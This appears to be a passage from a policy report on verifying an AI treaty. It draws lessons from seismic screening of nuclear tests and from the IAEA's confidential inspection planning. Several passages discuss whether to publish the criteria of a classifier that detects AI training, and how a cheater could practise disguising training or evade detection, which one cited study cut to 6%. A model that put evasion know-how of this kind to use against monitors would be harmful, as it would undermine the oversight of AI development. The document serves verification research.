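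A shallow earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb. An explosion is over in milliseconds, while an earthquake lasts from seconds to a few minutes (Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues, 2015, *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*). An explosion also starts from a small cavity, whereas an earthquake involves a long stretch of fault. A brief push from a small source puts relatively more energy into fast vibrations, and less into slow ones, than a longer slip along a fault. Woods, Kedar and Helmberger (1993), in *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant*, describe explosions as significantly richer in short-period energy.

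Deep earthquakes produce weak surface waves, so they can look like explosions on this measure. The data centre can recognise many of them by their depth instead, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down.

Experts disagree about how well they understand the physics. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, call the physical basis of the comparison "quite mature". (This is Dale Anderson of Los Alamos National Laboratory, not the Ross Anderson who modelled software bugs.) Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, says it is still not fully understood, because North Korea's first three nuclear tests had a higher Ms than other explosions with a similar mb.

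### Assuming an explosion until the data show otherwise

The screening test's starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that an event has the characteristics of an explosion. The data centre screens the event out only if the measurements are clearly inconsistent with that assumption, so an event with ambiguous measurements stays on the list.

The test uses the quantity Ms − β·mb, where β is a fixed number that describes how fast Ms grows with mb. This quantity is higher on average for shallow earthquakes than for known explosions. The p-value is the chance that an explosion would score at least as high as the event being tested. If the p-value is near zero, the event is very unlikely to be an explosion, and the data centre can screen it out.

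Screening out a real explosion has the same effect as failing to detect it. Anderson and colleagues warn that this could have grave consequences, including loss of life, so the test ban's data centre sets the test to make this mistake very rarely. Many harmless events therefore stay on the list. This is a fairly small burden because nobody has to explain an earthquake, whereas the operator of an AI data centre would have to answer questions about permitted work that stayed on a list of possible training runs.

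### The North Korean test of 2009

North Korea announced a nuclear test on 25 May 2009. The International Data Centre (IDC) calculated an mb of 4.5 from 45 stations and an Ms of 3.6 from 15. Koch's *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, a study for Germany's national data centre, reports that the IDC kept the event on its list but came close to screening it out as an earthquake.

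Anderson and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way the usual calculation handled errors. They described the measurement at each station as

Ms − β·mb = μ + model error + station noise,

where μ is the average for explosions or for earthquakes, depending on which kind of event it is. Station noise differs from station to station, for example because of wind or traffic near the instrument. Model error is the same at every station for a given event. It comes from anything about the event that the correction formulas get wrong, such as its depth or the type of rock around it.

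Averaging reduces only the station noise. If the rock at a test site makes surface waves 0.3 units larger than the formulas predict, the average will be about 0.3 too high whether it covers 27 stations or 1,000. An analyst who forgets this will greatly overestimate the average's precision.

Anderson and colleagues estimated both kinds of error using 1,906 station records from 59 Soviet, Chinese and French nuclear explosions and 129 other events, mainly earthquakes and mining activity, from 1964 to 2000. They repeated the estimates on 5,000 random samples of the records to see how far off the estimates could be, then chose cautious values. They left the 2009 test out of this calibration so that they could use it as a fair trial.

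The data for that nuclear test were an mb of 4.62 and Ms values from 27 stations. With model error included, the p-value was 0.15, so the event stayed on the list. Without it, the p-value was practically zero, and the statistical test would have screened out a nuclear explosion.

Anderson and Selby later presented the calculation to the treaty's technical working group in Vienna. The test statistic, Z, is

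Z = (Ms − mb − μ₀) / √(τ² + σ²/n),

where μ₀ is the average for explosions, τ² is the variance of the model error, σ² is the variance of the station noise and n is the number of stations. They set β to 1, μ₀ to −1.4, τ² to 0.15 and σ² to 0.1, and the average Ms was 3.687:

Z = (3.687 − 4.62 + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/27) = 0.467 / 0.392 = 1.19.

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.12, close to the earlier 0.15. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of stations, assuming they would have measured the same average Ms.

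| Stations | p-value without model error | p-value with model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 27 | Practically 0 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.11 |

If the test ignores model error, each added station makes the wrong answer look more certain. Including model error keeps the p-value from falling below about 0.11, however many stations are added. The corrected test still doesn't identify the event confidently, since about one explosion in eight would look this much like an earthquake.

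Koch's study shows how large an error shared between stations can be. Six of the data centre's 15 stations gave an Ms 0.2 to 0.5 units above the average, and seven were about as far below it. The high values all came from stations to the west and northwest of the test site. Koch found seven more stations in that direction with usable surface waves, and including them raised the average from 3.6 to 3.74. Stations in Germany's network gave an average about 0.1 higher still. The added data made the explosion look more like an earthquake, and Koch concluded that the old criterion might well have screened it out if these stations had been included.

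### The old line and the new one

The data centre's criterion in 2009 was a line on a graph of Ms against mb:

Ms = 1.25·mb − 2.2.

It screened out an event whose Ms was above the line by more than the margin of error. After both of North Korea's first two tests came close to failing this test, Selby, Marshall and Bowers re-examined 409 past underground nuclear explosions. In 2012 they proposed a line with a slope of 1 instead of 1.25:

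Ms = mb − 0.64.

The choice of line matters a great deal for the 2009 test.

| Measurements | mb | Ms | Distance above the old line | Distance below the new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Data Centre | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Koch, with more stations | 4.5 | 3.74 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Anderson and Selby | 4.62 | 3.69 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The explosion fell on the earthquake side of the old line and the explosion side of the new one in all three sets of measurements. Under the old line, only the margin of error kept it on the list.

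The new line is higher than the old one at any mb below 6.24. At an mb of 4.5, surface waves have to be about 2.7 times as large as before to reach it. The revision therefore keeps more explosions on the list, but also more earthquakes. Any government can work out this trade-off because both lines are public. The record of past explosions is also public, and Selby, Marshall and Bower's *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* gives the source of each magnitude.

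### What the treaty text makes public

The official treaty text, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), sets out the details of screening in several parts of its Protocol but contains no screening line. It is published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force.

| Part of the Protocol | Rule for the test ban | Equivalent for a workload classifier |
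|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 | Lists quantities that screening may use | Feature list |
| Paragraph 17 | Puts the criteria in a manual that members approve | Parameters and threshold |
| Paragraph 18 | Leaves the final judgement to each state | What an alarm means |
| Paragraph 20 | Gives every member the raw and processed data | Access to recordings |
| Paragraph 21 | Lets a state have its own criteria applied | A private threshold |
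| Paragraph 22(b) | Lets a state install its own software | Private features |

Annex 2 lists 11 seismic quantities that the data centre "may" use, including the location and depth of the event, the ratio of surface waves to body waves, and the direction in which the ground first moves. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and the annex gives no thresholds. These belong in the data centre's operational manual, which paragraph 17 requires the centre to develop progressively. Members can therefore correct a bad threshold without renegotiating the treaty. The conference that is supposed to approve the first version of the manual can't meet until the treaty is in force, so the present criteria are still provisional.

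Under paragraph 18, the data centre has to publish a number for each event showing how far it meets the criteria. Governments can then see a narrow miss like the one in 2009, which a plain pass or fail would not have shown. Events that the centre screens out stay in the bulletin, and any member can look at the recordings. Governments, not the centre, judge whether a country has tested a weapon, and they can disagree, as they have about a small event near China's Lop Nur test site in 2020.

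Paragraphs 21 and 22(b) allow private detectors alongside the common one. If a government thinks the standard criteria are too lenient, it can give the data centre stricter ones, and the centre will apply them automatically and free of charge. It can also have the centre install its own software to calculate quantities that aren't in the manual. The results are the requesting state's own product. Paragraph 20(c) requires that all members can see the results when the centre's experts analyse an event for one state, but paragraph 21 has no such requirement for national screening.

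This keeps the national criteria only partly secret, since the data centre's staff have to run them. A government that wants more secrecy can download the recordings and analyse them itself. Either way, it doesn't have to persuade others to accept its private criteria, because it uses them only to decide where to look. To convince other governments, it can point to recordings that they also have.

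An AI treaty could copy most of this, but probably not paragraph 20. Seismic recordings reveal little about the host country apart from the events themselves, whereas recordings from an AI data centre could reveal details of a state's models, so the state would be reluctant to give them to every member. Paragraph 22(b) suggests an alternative, in which each government sends its private classifier to wherever the recordings are kept and gets back only the result, though it would have to trust whoever ran the program.

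### Public criteria, restricted results

The CTBTO has been more guarded about the results of screening than about the method. Under its *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, contractors could receive the recordings and bulletins they needed for their work, but not bulletins that incorporated event screening criteria. Each contract could name at most three people to request data, and contractors had to submit publications in advance.

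A contractor who had the two magnitudes could still have applied the published line with a pocket calculator, so the restriction did little to protect the method. It did prevent outsiders from quoting an official result about an event in a particular country. That was perhaps its purpose, since a bulletin that fails to screen out an event could easily look like an accusation. An AI treaty might likewise publish its classifier but give the results for individual data centres only to member governments.

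### Why publication does little harm

A state that knows the published threshold doesn't automatically know how to get past it. The criterion has a physical explanation, though an incomplete one, and a state can't easily change the physics. It can read that explosions have a low surface-wave magnitude (Ms) for their body-wave magnitude (mb), but it can't make a nuclear explosion last as long as an earthquake.

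Disguising a test would also be very hard to practise. A state that wanted to find out whether a disguise worked would have to set off a nuclear explosion, and stations in other countries would record it. The data centre used 59 stations to locate the 2009 test. A cheater under an AI treaty could try a disguise on its own chips, beside its own meter, as many times as it liked. This difference probably matters more than any other for deciding what to publish. Experience with the test ban shows that publishing criteria can be safe when each attempt is conspicuous, but it is much weaker evidence that publishing is safe when nobody else can see the attempts.

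A disguise that worked against one discriminant might still fail against another. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (2000) describes an early system that used an event's depth, how its Ms compared with its mb, whether it was offshore, and ratios between different kinds of high-frequency wave. The system's developers tried these criteria on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, including two Chinese nuclear tests, and on 93 older explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

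The ratio of high-frequency P waves to S waves distinguishes explosions from their aftershocks well in North Korea. Explosions produce relatively strong P waves, which compress the rock as they travel, and relatively weak S waves, which shake it from side to side. In *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, Kitov and Rozhkov (2017) compared the country's six nuclear tests with six aftershocks and found that the ratios of the two groups were at least 20 standard deviations apart. They caution that the result applies only to aftershocks of these tests and doesn't directly extend to natural earthquakes in the area.

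Anderson and Selby suggested two standard ways to combine several tests into one. Fisher's method adds up the evidence. With two independent tests, it multiplies their p-values to get q, and the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q). Suppose a deep earthquake has a p-value of 0.3 on the magnitude test, because its surface waves are weak, and 0.0001 on a depth test. Then q is 0.00003 and the combined p-value is about 0.0003, low enough to screen it out. If the 2009 explosion had a p-value of 0.12 on magnitude and 0.5 on depth, the combined figure would be 0.23 and it would stay on the list. (Apart from the 0.12, these p-values are invented.)

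Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. For two tests and an overall error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.5%. A disguised explosion would need to resemble an earthquake on only one test to be screened out, so adding an unreliable test could help a cheater. Extra discriminants give better protection when a government uses them to re-examine events that the standard criteria have screened out.

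### Who found the error

The people who corrected the criterion worked outside the International Data Centre. Koch was at a German federal institute, Selby and his co-authors were British, and most of Anderson's team worked at American laboratories. They could all test the published line, and Anderson's team could also use magnitudes from the International Seismological Centre, a separate body that collects earthquake data. If the data centre had kept its line secret, outsiders could still have seen that the 2009 test had an unusually high Ms, but they could not have seen how close the centre had come to screening it out.

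Smaller countries can use the published criteria too. Sianipar and colleagues, at Indonesia's state college of meteorology, applied the revised line to North Korea's first three tests and found all three fell on the explosion side. Outsiders have also challenged a suspicion of cheating. A 2015 report had concluded that a tiny event in North Korea in May 2010 was a nuclear explosion. Seismologists led by a team at Columbia University compared two types of wave and found the event was probably an earthquake, according to *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* (2016).

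Researchers continue to check less prominent parts of the system, including how the data centre's software matches surface waves to events. *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (Condon, Keeble and Selby, 2022) identifies three situations in which this matching can go wrong. In one, the software assigns waves from a distant event to a closer one. Such a mistake changes the Ms, so an event could be misclassified even if the screening line were perfect.

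These successes depended on governments paying for expert laboratories and on North Korea announcing its tests, which let everyone check the screening result against the right answer. If an explosion is missed and never discovered, nobody can learn from the error, even if the criteria are public.

### What the criteria can miss

Comparing Ms with mb works less well for small events because their surface waves are often too weak to measure. Woods and colleagues were working on this problem in 1993, using stations closer to the event. In 2009, only a third as many stations contributed to the data centre's Ms estimates as to its mb estimates.

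Nearby earthquakes can also hide a very small explosion. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then added them to recordings of natural activity. An advanced signal detector found 97% of explosions equivalent to 1.7 tons of TNT against ordinary background noise, but only 37% when an earthquake's signal overlapped with the explosion's, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). The result contradicts a 2012 report that earthquakes couldn't mask explosions. Overlapping signals also reduced detection of small earthquakes within a swarm from 92% to 16%, so monitors may be undercounting them.

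Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) gives two conditions for an earthquake to hide an explosion. The explosion must be so small that only one group of instruments can detect it, and it must not leak radioactive material that other sensors could find. The Hiroshima bomb was almost 9,000 times as powerful as the explosion in the study. But the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so an earthquake's ability to hide a small one is a gap in monitoring.

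Secret criteria wouldn't close this gap. In the masking study, the detector missed the explosion, so there would have been no event to screen. More instruments near the test site would probably help far more than a hidden threshold. The same goes for training that leaves no usable trace in a workload classifier's sensor.

A bigger weakness in the case for publication is that the seismic criteria may never have been tested against an attempt to evade them. The 409 explosions were weapons tests, and there is little reason to think that the countries responsible were trying to imitate an earthquake's Ms. North Korea announced its tests, so it had nothing to gain from disguising them, yet the one in 2009 was nearly screened out. The record shows that experts can improve published criteria, but not how well those criteria would detect a test by a government that had studied them and wanted to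 hide it.

### Known explosions and known training runs

Like an explosion, training has a physical signature that a cheater can't avoid, because it uses extra energy. But Rahman and Tajdari's evaders cut detection to 6%, and nothing comparable has happened to the seismic criteria. Earthquakes also don't change, whereas chips and training methods can change within a couple of years. An explosion from 1964 was still useful for calibrating a test in 2011.

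Nobody has published a collection of AI training runs comparable to the nuclear explosions that Selby and colleagues used. Several governments carried out those explosions over decades, and they were full-sized tests of the kind the treaty bans. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 867 training runs, about twice the number of explosions, but the runs were short and the same two researchers made them all. A comparable collection would contain large training runs by different developers on thousands of chips, with trustworthy labels.

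This gap is easier to fill than the seismic one would have been, because training a model is legal and developers could record large runs before a treaty restricted them, while nobody can set off a nuclear bomb to calibrate a seismometer. The 1973 article pointed out that monitors could test their screening of earthquakes before a test ban existed. Inspectors could do the same with permitted AI work, which would cause most false alarms.

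They would need many different workloads, because long recordings of a few wouldn't be enough. A long recording of one program contains thousands of five-second windows, but all the windows share any model error, just as the 27 stations did in 2009. If one permitted program looks like training, the classifier may flag nearly every window of it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found five loads like this.

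Suppose inspectors test a classifier on 1,000 windows from each of ten permitted programs, and it flags every window from one program and none from the others. The measured false alarm rate is 10%. If they treat the 10,000 windows as independent samples, they get a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If they instead treat the ten programs as the independent samples, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 25%. A published false alarm rate should therefore come with the number of separate programs tested.

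Examples of disguised training would be the hardest part of the record to collect. Researchers can invent disguises and record them, but they can't know whether a government would use the same ones. The seismic record has the same gap, and a cheater with a data centre has many more chances to practise disguising training than a country has to practise disguising nuclear tests.

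## Confidential inspection plans and the State-Level Concept dispute at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects countries to check that they don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It publishes the rules for these inspections but keeps its plan for each country confidential. From 2012 to 2014, its member states argued about how it made those plans, and members of an AI treaty could easily have the same argument about a secret classifier.

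Most countries have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the declared amounts with their own measurements and look for undeclared material and activities. The IAEA told its members in *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that it aims for credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible.

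Some of the numbers behind these checks are public. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a nuclear explosive, and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If that much goes missing at once, inspectors aim to notice within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing, such as natural uranium. They aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. A country can therefore know the IAEA's detection targets without knowing exactly what the inspectors will do.

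| Item | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | Everyone |
| Significant quantities and detection-time goals | Everyone |
| Inspection approach for one country | IAEA staff who need it, who discuss the relevant parts with that country |
| Yearly plan for one country | IAEA staff who need it, who agree practical arrangements with that country |
| Inspection results for one country | IAEA staff who need them, and that country through formal statements |
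| Detailed yearly report on all countries | Governments, for official use only |
| Summary of the yearly conclusions | Everyone, once the IAEA's Board of Governors authorises it |

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the agency's confidentiality rules in 1997. Staff must keep safeguards information secret even after they leave. Documents that go to many governments are harder to protect. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) is a restricted annual report, but a law blog has posted it, along with the two restricted reports at the centre of the dispute.

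### From routes to a bomb to a yearly plan

From the late 1980s, the IAEA relied on its Safeguards Criteria, a fixed list of checks for each type of nuclear facility, including how often inspectors should visit and how thorough they should be. These checks covered only facilities that countries had declared, and the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1997 its Board approved a model additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA began using individual approaches for some countries in 2001, and since 2004 it has called the idea behind them the State-Level Concept.

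For a country with a comprehensive agreement, IAEA staff begin with acquisition path analysis. They work out every technically plausible route by which the country could get material for a bomb, without judging whether it wants one. Each step on a route then gives them a technical objective, which is to detect that step. The 2014 report gives the example of a country that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. (The checks in the last column come from the IAEA's lists for similar objectives.)

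| Step on the route | Technical objective | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the declared plant | Detect the missing uranium | Inspections, comparing accounts with measurements |
| Make it into targets at a hidden site | Detect the target-making | Satellite images, trade data |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium | Detect misuse of the reactor | Inspections, checks of the reactor's design |
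| Extract the plutonium at a hidden site | Detect the extraction | Environmental samples, visits under the additional protocol |

Detecting any one step could expose the whole route. If inspectors had an independent 20% chance of noticing each of the four steps, they would notice at least one about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4). Similarly, a workload classifier covers only one step towards a secret AI model. The state must also obtain and power the chips, so if inspectors checked those steps too, the classifier might not have to catch nearly every training run.

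The staff next decide which objectives matter most. They consider the country's technical abilities, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, and how many routes depend on the same step. For each objective they try to find more than one suitable check, so that they can compare costs and keep some flexibility. They record all this in an internal document called the State-level approach.

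An annual implementation plan turns the approach into a schedule for one year. In countries that have the additional protocol and where the IAEA has found no sign of diverted material or hidden activities, inspectors don't have to pursue every objective every year. The yearly plan is probably the most useful thing to keep secret there, since it would show a cheater which routes were getting less attention. Staff can change the plan during the year if they find something that needs follow-up.

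The IAEA doesn't give the inspected country the full approach, so its government may not know how the agency ranked the country's possible routes to a bomb. IAEA staff do discuss the relevant parts with the government, especially the checks they want to carry out at its facilities, and the two sides agree on practical arrangements. The government should also tell the IAEA in advance when its facilities will refuel or take inventory. Afterwards, the IAEA sends the government statements on the inspections and the conclusions drawn from them.

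### Two reports and a year of consultations

The State-Level Concept had been in use for years before it became controversial. VCDNP (2021), a research centre in Vienna, dates the heated disagreement to 2012, when some member states complained about the concept and how IAEA staff had communicated it. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) reports that the staff had used several names for their reforms, and some governments couldn't tell whether they all meant the same thing. Governments also wanted to know which countries the concept would apply to, and whether the IAEA's investigation of Iran was a trial run for inspections elsewhere.

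In September 2012 the General Conference, which represents all member states, asked the IAEA's Director General for an explanation. The answer came the following August in an 11-page report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). It listed six factors that could make inspections differ between countries:

- the type of agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the country
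- the country's nuclear facilities and technical abilities
- the quality of its system for tracking nuclear material
- whether the IAEA can use certain methods there, such as remote monitoring
- how well the country and the IAEA cooperate
- the IAEA's past experience of inspecting it

The Director General assured members that staff would assess these factors objectively and leave politics out. But the report gave only brief examples of how a factor would change the inspections. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, writes that the report triggered "a decidedly vitriolic response" and that some members began to question measures that had been in place since the early 1990s. Many states objected to mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution, according to Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013). The Board only took note of the report, and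 the Director General promised a fuller one.

IAEA staff then invited written comments, received 18 replies and held six technical meetings with member states. In its supplementary report of August 2014, which was over 60 pages long, the IAEA assured members that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and require no extra information from countries, and that measuring and accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of inspections. It also promised not to use the concept to get the access that only an additional protocol allows, or to shift inspections from one group of countries to another.

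The Board took note of this report too. At the General Conference that September, Russia's delegate pointed out that taking note meant neither approval nor disapproval, and proposed writing many of the assurances into the yearly resolution. *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), the IAEA's minutes of the debate, records that Brazil also proposed a list of assurances, Egypt wanted more specific references to them, and Argentina still had technical and legal concerns. Australia's delegate was willing to consider proposals that matched the report but not ones that went beyond it.

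One Russian proposal went further by requiring IAEA staff to describe the information behind their suspicions to the Board and defend it in an open discussion. This would apply when the IAEA suspected hidden activities in a country without an additional protocol and found that the country wasn't cooperating. The US delegate objected that the proposal seemed to go beyond anything the Board had discussed.

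The General Conference adopted by consensus a resolution that stressed the main assurances and required the inspected country's agreement on any practical arrangements for inspections that weren't already in place. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian ambassador, welcomed this as "a serious improvement" because some states had feared that consultations would turn into briefings at which the IAEA simply told them its plans. But he was still asking for more in a speech a month later (Berdennikov, 2014, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*).

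| Concern | Assurance in the 2014 report | What Berdennikov still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could treat some countries unfairly | Only six factors count, and all are objective | A complete list of what counts under each factor |
| Rivals could supply false information | Staff check all information before acting on it | Disclosure of its origin and an open debate in the Board |
| Staff could keep searching a country that has no additional protocol | The concept is no substitute for the protocol | A Board decision if the country's explanation isn't good enough |

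The states that objected therefore won written limits and more consultation, but the IAEA didn't have to publish its plans for individual countries.

### Fixed criteria against professional judgement

Berdennikov argued that the old criteria left little room for politics. The amount and type of nuclear material and the type of facility determined the inspections, so countries with the same obligations got the same treatment. Under the State-Level Concept, inspectors might visit a plant in one country four times a year and a similar plant in another country twice. They might have a good reason, such as late reports from the first country. But neither government sees the other's full plan, so the first would find it hard to tell whether the extra visits were justified or biased.

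He also called two of the six factors, a country's cooperation and the IAEA's experience there, subjective because they depend on the opinions of IAEA staff. The IAEA disagrees, since it can record facts such as whether a report arrived on time. Both have a point, since lateness is a fact but someone still has to decide how many extra inspections a late report justifies.

Hibbs suggests that Russia's objections also had political motives. The objections grew after July 2012, when President Putin told his ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously, and Russian diplomats knew that many of the people guiding the reforms had worked for American government laboratories and agencies. Even so, Hibbs calls Russia's questions good ones that the IAEA had to answer. Calls for openness came from the West as well as from states suspicious of it. FDD (2017), a think tank in Washington, argued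 that the IAEA should protect confidential information but let the international community track how the agency meets its obligations.

The main argument for judgement is that a government can plan around fixed criteria. If it knows how often and how thoroughly inspectors will check each declared plant, it can do its secret work somewhere else, as Iraq did. Fixed criteria also spend money in odd places. In 2014 the 53 countries with individual approaches had 75% of all the nuclear material under safeguards and took about half of the inspection budget. Another 55 countries had comprehensive agreements but no additional protocol, and so were still under the old criteria. They had 2% of the material and took more than 20% of the budget, which is at least 15 times as much per unit of material. (Part of this gap is unavoidable, because even a country with very little material needs some inspections.)

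These arguments support using judgement to decide where to inspect, but they don't show that the method has to be secret. The IAEA defended the concept mainly as a better use of its resources. It could publish how each factor changes the number of inspections and still hide the dates. Knowing the number would help a cheater, but much less than knowing the dates would.

Information from third parties is harder to disclose. Berdennikov worried that intelligence services would feed the IAEA false allegations, or use its inspectors to test their own reports. An accused country would want to know where a claim came from, but governments would share much less if the IAEA had to reveal its sources. Russia has benefited from this confidentiality too, since it gave the IAEA information about South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s and about Iraq in 2002.

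The IAEA wrote in its 2014 report that very little of the information it uses comes from third parties, and that some of this information had turned out not to be credible. Staff follow up a claim by approaching the country concerned. For example, after Israeli agents stole documents from a site in Tehran in 2018, the IAEA used information from the documents to ask for access to a location in the city's suburbs. Hibbs (2020) reports in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* that inspectors took six environmental samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, although Iran had declared neither the material nor the location.

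The stolen documents only had to justify a visit, and the IAEA could then rely on samples its own inspectors took. The US tax service's secret formula plays a similar role in choosing audits. Despite the samples, Russia still objected that the IAEA was singling out Iran.

### Inspections without warning

Suppose inspectors visited a store of spent fuel on the first day of every third month. An operator could remove some fuel on the second day and have almost three months to use it or disguise the loss. If the dates were random, the operator couldn't count on having that time, even if they knew there would be four visits a year.

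By 2014 the IAEA had schemes for short-notice inspections at 46 facilities in 13 countries and for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 countries. It reported that random inspections had covered more of the material at bulk-handling plants, which process nuclear material in loose forms such as powder or gas, and had increased deterrence. Deterrence is much harder to measure than coverage, and the report had no figures for either.

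Some of these schemes use "mailbox" declarations. The operator regularly sends the IAEA an electronic record of the plant's operations. The system time-stamps each record, and the operator can't withdraw or change it afterward. Inspectors then visit at random and compare the plant with the record, so an operator who wants to hide something has to lie before knowing whether anyone will check.

This would transfer well to AI data centres. An operator could file a sealed log of the jobs on each group of chips, and inspectors could pick a few groups at random and compare the log with the recordings or the machines. The operator could know everything about this procedure except which groups the inspectors would pick. (The next section but one works out how many random checks a treaty would need.)

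Surprise inspections still depend on the inspected country's help. Inspectors who have to apply for a visa before each trip can't arrive unannounced, so the additional protocol provides for multiple-entry visas. The operator also has to let them in quickly. The IAEA therefore arranges access with the government in advance, and uses other methods if the government can't support random visits. Data centres would need similar preparation, because a day's delay at the gate could give a cheater enough time to stop a training run.

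### The practice in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA kept the State-Level Concept and made it more standardised. It finished updating the 53 existing approaches in 2016, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In 2019 it started a project to make the approaches more consistent, which led to a revised procedure in 2024. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a public report by the Director General, explains the new method in some detail.

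IAEA staff now estimate how long a country would need to complete each route to a bomb. They classify routes of two years or less as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material get higher detection goals, and therefore more inspections. Each technical objective has a performance target, and together the targets have to meet the goals for all the routes. The instructions for setting the targets are internal.

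To make the estimates consistent, the IAEA defined a model hidden facility with standard processing times. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped, including some from Russia and Brazil, which had both asked for firmer assurances in 2014. These governments could therefore influence an important part of the method without seeing any other country's plan. IAEA staff also explained the revised procedure to 25 members of the Board and asked for their views.

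By June 2025 the IAEA had used the refined method for 45 countries, all with an additional protocol and a clean record. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell, which is reassuring for states that feared extra inspections. But the report doesn't name the few countries where the number rose, so outsiders can't check whether the IAEA treated them fairly. The IAEA is still adapting the method for countries without a clean record or an additional protocol, where disagreements seem more likely.

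The IAEA has also begun to use machine learning to review images from its surveillance cameras. It has authorised this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it at one in Japan. The software mainly saves inspectors time, but this is an early example of an international inspectorate using something like a classifier.

VCDNP found that members were still debating the State-Level Concept in 2021, although the General Conference's 2024 resolution again welcomed the explanations in the supplementary report. The IAEA's biggest problem in 2026 has been lack of access, which neither publishing inspection plans nor keeping them secret would fix. IAEA (2026), a Board document on Iran, expresses grave concern that inspectors had been unable to verify the country's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. In September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20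 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026).

### Rules for choosing a secret classifier

States have mostly accepted that the IAEA keeps its inspection plans confidential. Safeguards agreements set out what inspectors may do, the Board of Governors oversees the staff, and each country has a say in how inspections work at its own facilities. The dispute over the State-Level Concept began when governments couldn't see how the staff would choose between plans.

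The equivalent for a classifier would be a threshold that differs between countries. Suppose an inspectorate receives intelligence about one state and lowers the threshold there, which raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. If that state and its rival each run 10,000 permitted workloads, the first gets about 300 false alarms and the second about 100. The first state would notice that inspectors were questioning it three times as often and might conclude that the classifier was biased. An agreement could avoid much of this suspicion by using one threshold for everyone, or by publishing what can justify a different threshold and how much it can differ.

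The inspectorate could still keep the classifier's parameters and the schedule of checks secret, if members trusted it with them. It should also explain its selection rules before using them. The IAEA had been using approaches tailored to individual states for 12 years when it produced the 2013 report, and by then some governments suspected that the staff were improvising the rules.

The IAEA is a weaker precedent for an agreement between major powers. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, have only voluntary offer agreements. Each decides which civilian facilities to offer, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The countries that accepted confidential plans for all their nuclear material were mainly ones that had given up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty between the United States and China would require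 both governments to accept more intrusive checks than they ever have from the IAEA, so they might also insist on seeing more of the detection method.

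## Whether uncertainty about detection deters cheating

A detector can prevent cheating without ever catching anyone if governments believe it would catch them often enough. That belief depends partly on what the inspecting side reveals, so secrecy can change how much governments cheat even when it doesn't change how well the detector works. Researchers study this with inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may want to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control work in the 1960s.

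### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state can either comply with a treaty or do one secret training run. Complying is worth 0. Cheating gains the state G if nobody detects it and costs it S if inspectors catch it. If the state thinks that the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pS.

The state complies if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G/(G + S).

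With a gain of G = 1 and a penalty of S = 4, the limit is 0.20. The state complies even if cheating would go undetected up to 80% of the time, because the penalty is four times the gain. If the penalty only equalled the gain, the limit would be 0.50.

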